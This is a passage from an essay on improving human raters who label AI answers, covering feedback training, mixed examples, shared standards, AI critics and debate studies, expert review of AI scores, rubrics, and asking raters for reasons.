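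A developer could write a similar sheet for the checkout pair. It would tell raters to find the sentence about when to stop the test, then check whether the answer fixes the number of visitors in advance or sets a stricter threshold for repeated looks at the results. This may be enough to move a rater who has never heard of optional stopping from Answer B to Answer A.

Carlson's part in the study also suggests how to write the sheet. He circled the right region, but the researchers put the contrast into words, and he agreed with it when they showed him a sketch. Statisticians may likewise find it easier to mark the faulty sentence in 50 answers than to explain how they find errors.

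### Practice with feedback

Some categories can't be identified by a single feature. Two samples of inflamed skin can look very different under a microscope, and an inflamed sample can look like a tumour in places. DiGirolamo and colleagues therefore taught novices mainly through examples. Twenty undergraduates sorted images of skin samples into five categories, one normal and four abnormal. After each choice, the program gave the right answer and highlighted the abnormal area, if there was one. It stopped showing a category once the student had identified it correctly, and quickly enough, three times in a row. Training took 45 minutes on average and included about 315 images, counting repeats.

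The students then saw images for half a second each and judged whether the skin was normal. Their $d'$ was 1.06, which corresponds to about 70% correct for someone with no bias. It was nearly as high, at 1.03, for images that had not appeared in the training, so they had learned more than particular pictures. They still had difficulty telling the four kinds of abnormality apart. When they correctly called an image abnormal, they named the right kind 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

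The study did not test participants before the training or include an untrained group, so it is unclear how much of the 1.06 came from practice. Some abnormal samples may look odd even to untrained people.

Even when the students said they were guessing, their $d'$ was 0.68. A rater's vague suspicion about an answer may therefore be informative, and a developer who accepts only objections with a stated reason could throw away useful labels.

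The students who learned the normal category in fewer trials were later better at detecting abnormal images, at least when they felt they knew the answer. How quickly they learned the abnormal categories made no clear difference. DiGirolamo and colleagues suggest that training should teach people what normal looks like. The evidence is only a correlation among 20 students, but it is a reason to include many sound answers in a course for raters, as well as flawed ones.

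People can sometimes improve without feedback. In *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing*, 27 Spanish speakers who had never studied Japanese saw two characters, one after the other, and said whether they were the same. Over six sessions of 360 trials without feedback, their $d'$ rose from 1.03 to 2.13. The improvement carried over to new characters. In tests that showed the first character for 117 milliseconds, $d'$ was 1.53 before training, 2.89 afterwards, and 2.90 with new characters, though only 16 participants took this last test.

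These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the training. The researchers removed anyone whose $d'$ had not risen by at least 0.4 by the fifth training session, because they assumed these people weren't really trying. They also had no untrained group, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the task.

Practice without feedback would probably do little to help lay raters judge the checkout pair. They can already see that the two stopping rules differ, but they wouldn't learn which rule is sound even from a thousand unmarked pairs, and they might only get faster at choosing the friendlier answer.

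### Mixed examples

The order of training examples can affect how well people learn from them. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, showed 120 students 72 landscapes by 12 painters, for three seconds each. Half of the painters had all six of their pictures shown in a row, while the other painters' pictures were mixed together. The students then had to name the artist of new paintings. At the start of this test, they were right 61% of the time for painters from the mixed set and 35% for the others.

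Kornell and Bjork had expected people to learn more when each painter's works were shown together, because that should make it easier to notice what the works have in common. They think mixing probably helps because it puts different painters next to each other, so learners notice what distinguishes them. Later experiments with some of the same painters support this. Showing several artists' pictures side by side helped, but putting unrelated cartoons between one artist's pictures did not.

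Most of the students didn't realise that mixing had worked better. Although 78% did better on the mixed painters, 78% said that seeing each painter's work in a row was at least as effective. A developer who asks trainees which version of a course they preferred could easily keep the worse one.

The evidence for mixing is much weaker with text. *Similarity matters*, a meta-analysis of 59 studies, found that mixing raised learners' scores by 0.67 standard deviations for paintings and 0.34 for mathematical tasks. It found no clear effect for expository texts, and for lists of words grouping was better by 0.39. A course on checkout answers would fall somewhere between mathematics and expository text, so mixing is a sensible first choice, but a developer should test it against grouping.

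### Shared standards

The training described so far helps people tell things apart, but it doesn't help a rater who sees the error in Answer B and still prefers it for its clarity. That rater needs a different standard, which frame-of-reference training aims to provide. Psychologists developed it for managers who appraise employees. The trainer explains each quality the managers will rate and describes good, average and poor performance. The managers then score practice cases, compare their scores with experts' scores, and hear the reasons for any differences.

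For AI answers, the trainer could explain that advice that invalidates a test is a serious error, however well written, and that a dry tone is a minor one. Raters would score a dozen answers and see where they had been too generous. This would teach them how to weigh errors against style, which the instruction "choose the better answer" leaves open.

The target scores matter because they give raters a common standard. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health chatbots had also discussed practice ratings, but without target scores each could keep a personal standard. Target scores might have made them agree more, but only because they would have been applying the standard of whoever set the scores. Higher agreement after such training is therefore not evidence that the standard is right.

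### A course on peeking

A course for the checkout example could combine these methods. It would start with the one-minute sheet, because a sentence can tell people what they might otherwise need hundreds of examples to discover. Then it would move on to practice pairs.

The practice pairs need the same control for polish as the golden questions used for screening. At first, the two answers should differ only in the stopping rule, with both friendly in some pairs and both dry in others. Later pairs could have one friendly answer and one dry one, with the flaw equally often in each, so that raters practise ignoring the tone.

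Raters should get feedback right after each choice, with the faulty sentence highlighted, as in the training on skin samples. The feedback should also explain why repeated looks produce false positives.

The examples need to vary, or raters will learn to look for the phrase "once p falls below 0.05". The same mistake can appear as "keep the test running until the result is significant" or "if there's no difference by Friday, give it another week", and the test can be of a newsletter, a fertiliser or a school reading scheme. The course also needs sound answers that look suspicious. One could recommend testing for significance daily for ten days with a threshold of about 0.01, and another could recommend checking every day that the page still loads, without looking at the sales. A rater who has never seen such cases may start rejecting any answer that mentions daily checks. The course can also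 mix in other statistical errors, such as measuring 20 outcomes and reporting only the one that came out significant.

The rule for moving on has to be stricter than in the skin study. Someone guessing among five categories needs about 155 attempts, on average, to be right three times in a row, but someone guessing between the two options in a pair needs only 14. Requiring seven correct choices in a row raises that average to 254, by which time the developer will have noticed that the trainee isn't learning.

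Raters should take a test before and after the course, with different pairs each time and no feedback. Both tests should use subjects and wording that don't appear in the course. A group of raters who don't take the course should also do both tests. Without that group, the developer can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of having done the test before. If each test has 20 pairs, one rater's score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large for the developer to learn much about that rater. The average of 30 raters with similar ability has a standard error of about 2 points. Another test a month later would show whether the skill lasts.

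Training lay raters could save a lot of money, but none of the training experiments above involved comparing AI answers, so it is a guess that the course would work as well for text. If it gave lay raters the same $d'$ for peeking as the students had for skin samples, they would choose Answer A in about 77% of pairs. A majority of seven would choose it about 95% of the time if their mistakes were independent, compared with 97% for three experts. At €14 an hour and four minutes per pair, seven labels would cost about €6.50, less than one label from a statistician who charges €70 an hour and takes ten minutes.

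### The limits of training

Giving raters feedback requires knowing the correct answers. For peeking, anyone can find them by running a simulation, and chick sexers could check a doubtful bird by cutting it open. Nobody has correct answers for how explicitly a chatbot should state its limits, so a course that treated one psychiatrist's ratings as correct would teach that psychiatrist's opinions.

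Training also tends to be narrow. Transfer to new characters or new skin samples is still transfer within a category, so a developer who wants raters to catch errors in a hundred subjects may need a separate course for each.

Even within a subject, a course can cover only the errors its writers thought of. Practice helped the algebra pupils use rules they already knew, but most lay raters have no such knowledge of statistics. A minute of instruction can supply one missing fact, but a statistician can often work out that something is a mistake without having seen it before. Someone who has learned only to recognise examples of peeking lacks the knowledge to do this.

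The errors will change too. If trained raters reliably reject peeking, the reward model learns to give it low scores and the language model stops recommending it. Most of the remaining mistakes will be ones the course didn't cover, much as Bowkis and colleagues expect with AI agents that do safety research. The developer would therefore still need experts to look for new kinds of error and update the course regularly.

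A more basic objection is that training raters on peeking takes hundreds of pairs with known answers, which a developer could use to train a reward model directly. But people who understand why peeking is wrong may recognise it in forms that the pairs don't include, while a reward model may learn only the wording. The developer also needs people to check whether the reward model has learned the right thing. Both reasons are weak if the raters have merely memorised examples, so the explanation in the feedback may matter more than the number of pairs.

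### AI critics

Instead of training raters, a developer can give them information about each pair. For example, an AI critic could write under Answer B that stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 makes false positives much more likely. A lay rater would then have the missing fact while comparing the answers. The critic could provide this kind of help in any subject where it is competent.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by language models helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code. The models also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up with the models they check.

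*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when such help works. The judges were AI models, each weaker than the model whose answers it judged. The stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, the judge also heard from a critic, which said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In the comparison version, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer. The researchers could check every verdict, because programs either pass their tests or fail, and each puzzle has one right answer.

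They measured the judges' performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
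| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Fewer wrong approvals is the improvement a developer wants most, because approving a wrong answer teaches the language model to repeat it.

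In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic had said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked solutions much less often after hearing from a critic. Instead, it treated the critic's opinion as testimony and summarised it. Because there were only five pairings, and the two conditions were always present or absent together, the study doesn't show which matters more.

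A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A developer can therefore show the judge an answer and one critique instead of running a debate.

These judges were language models, and human raters might respond differently. A critic that knows statistics would easily meet the first condition with a lay rater, but the second is more doubtful. A rater can run a program on the example that the critic says will break it, but a lay rater can't easily check a claim about false positive rates. The rater may just believe the critic, in which case the label contains only the critic's opinion. If the critic wrongly objected that Answer A's 14,000 visitors were far more than the test needed, the same rater might believe that too. The physicians had far more relevant knowledge than this rater, and they still accepted wrong advice much more often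 when it came with a citation.

A developer could make checking easier by asking the critic for evidence the rater can verify. For the checkout pair, this could be a link to a textbook page on optional stopping or a small simulation of peeking. The rater would then have to read the page or run the simulation before choosing.

### Experts who check an AI's scores

Experts can also get help from an AI, and they too have to notice when it is wrong. *EduPanel* tested this with 12 people who had teaching experience and at least an undergraduate degree. They watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and explanation for each quality, said how much they agreed, and could change their own score.

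The AI sometimes caught mistakes that all 12 experts missed. For example, the narrator of a video about meiosis said that DNA replicates during prophase I, when it actually replicates earlier, before cell division begins. The experts had all accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

After the experts saw the AI's scores, their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The real benefit was probably smaller, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. When the references were based only on the experts' own first ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Some of that improvement could also have come from rating the videos a second time, since no group did so without the AI.

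The researchers also replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong and to verify its scores, but not that anyone had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted scores and with 10% of the correct scores. This gives a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so they could distinguish false scores from correct ones to some extent but were reluctant to object. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

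They seldom changed their own scores, so these suffered less than one would expect from the 44%. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was false, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score. But they also revised only 17% of their scores where the AI was right, so they missed much of the possible benefit. Scoring before they saw the AI's score may have protected them. A developer who shows raters the AI's verdict first loses that protection and any record of the raters' independent judgment.

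### Rubrics or a simple choice

Another way to help raters is to give them a rubric, which tells them what to look for. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics written by experts improve on a simple choice between two answers, using 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a statute for a client or redrafting a clause. For each task, they told it to write an intermediate, a good and an excellent document, each meant to be more precise, complete and nuanced than the one before. For some tasks, a lawyer scored the three documents with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. For others, the same lawyer compared the documents two at a time and chose the better one.

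| | Choosing between two | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality document came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers | 0.91 | 0.15 |

The difference is larger in the pooled figures than it was for single judgements. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels in each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the 17 will be right about 93% of the time. A method that is right 54% of the time gains much less from pooling.

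Length explains much of the advantage of simple choices, because the higher-quality documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote some of the lower-quality documents to reverse which document in the pair was longer, then asked lawyers to compare the pairs again. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would have chosen the higher-quality document about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the rubrics favoured it. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of the preference for length may also be sound judgement, since a careful legal analysis may need to be long. But lawyers with a median of ten years' experience may also have relied on length as a surface cue, as lay raters do when it misleads them.

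The rubrics did badly partly because both documents got the same points on about three quarters of the comparisons for a single criterion. The experts had written the criteria for the tasks in general, not for differences in precision or nuance. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions the limitation period, a memo that only mentions it gets the same points as one that explains it well.

The result is therefore weak evidence against using rubrics for the checkout pair, where the difference between the answers is a definite error. The lawyers also already knew the law, so they had little to learn from the rubrics. A lay rater who reads "fixes the number of visitors in advance, or corrects for repeated looks" learns which point decides between the answers. Raters could also use both methods, checking that one point first and then choosing between the answers as a whole.

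### Asking for reasons

Some developers ask raters to explain their choices, hoping that this will make them think harder. One experiment suggests that it can make their judgments worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate several strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Some of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the others wrote about their choice of university subject. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for the students who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had.

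Wilson and Schooler found the same pattern when 243 students chose university courses. Students who analysed their reasons, or who evaluated every attribute of every course, made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. The researchers think that giving reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what matters. Evaluating many attributes seems instead to make the options look more alike, which may also be part of the problem with long rubrics.

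The jam result has some weaknesses. The MIT Press Reader points out that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have been relying on blurred memories. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five is too small a sample to prove much. A change of mind is also not necessarily for the worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that thinking about reasons could make people's attitudes better informed, but suggest that people's preferences are often satisfactory when nobody asks them to explain.

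That condition matters for AI answers. The students could taste roughly what the experts tasted, so their first impression was good and giving reasons could make it worse. Lay raters' first impression of the checkout pair is useless or favours the wrong answer, so asking for reasons can hardly make it less informative about the statistics. It might well make them favour the more polished answer more strongly, though, because "clear steps" and "friendly tone" are the reasons that come most easily to mind. A rater with a vague suspicion about the stopping rule, like the students who detected abnormal skin while believing that they were guessing, might also drop it because they couldn't justify it.

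The risk is smaller if the developer records the rater's choice before asking for the reason. Even then, raters who know the question is coming may start to prefer answers that are easy to defend.
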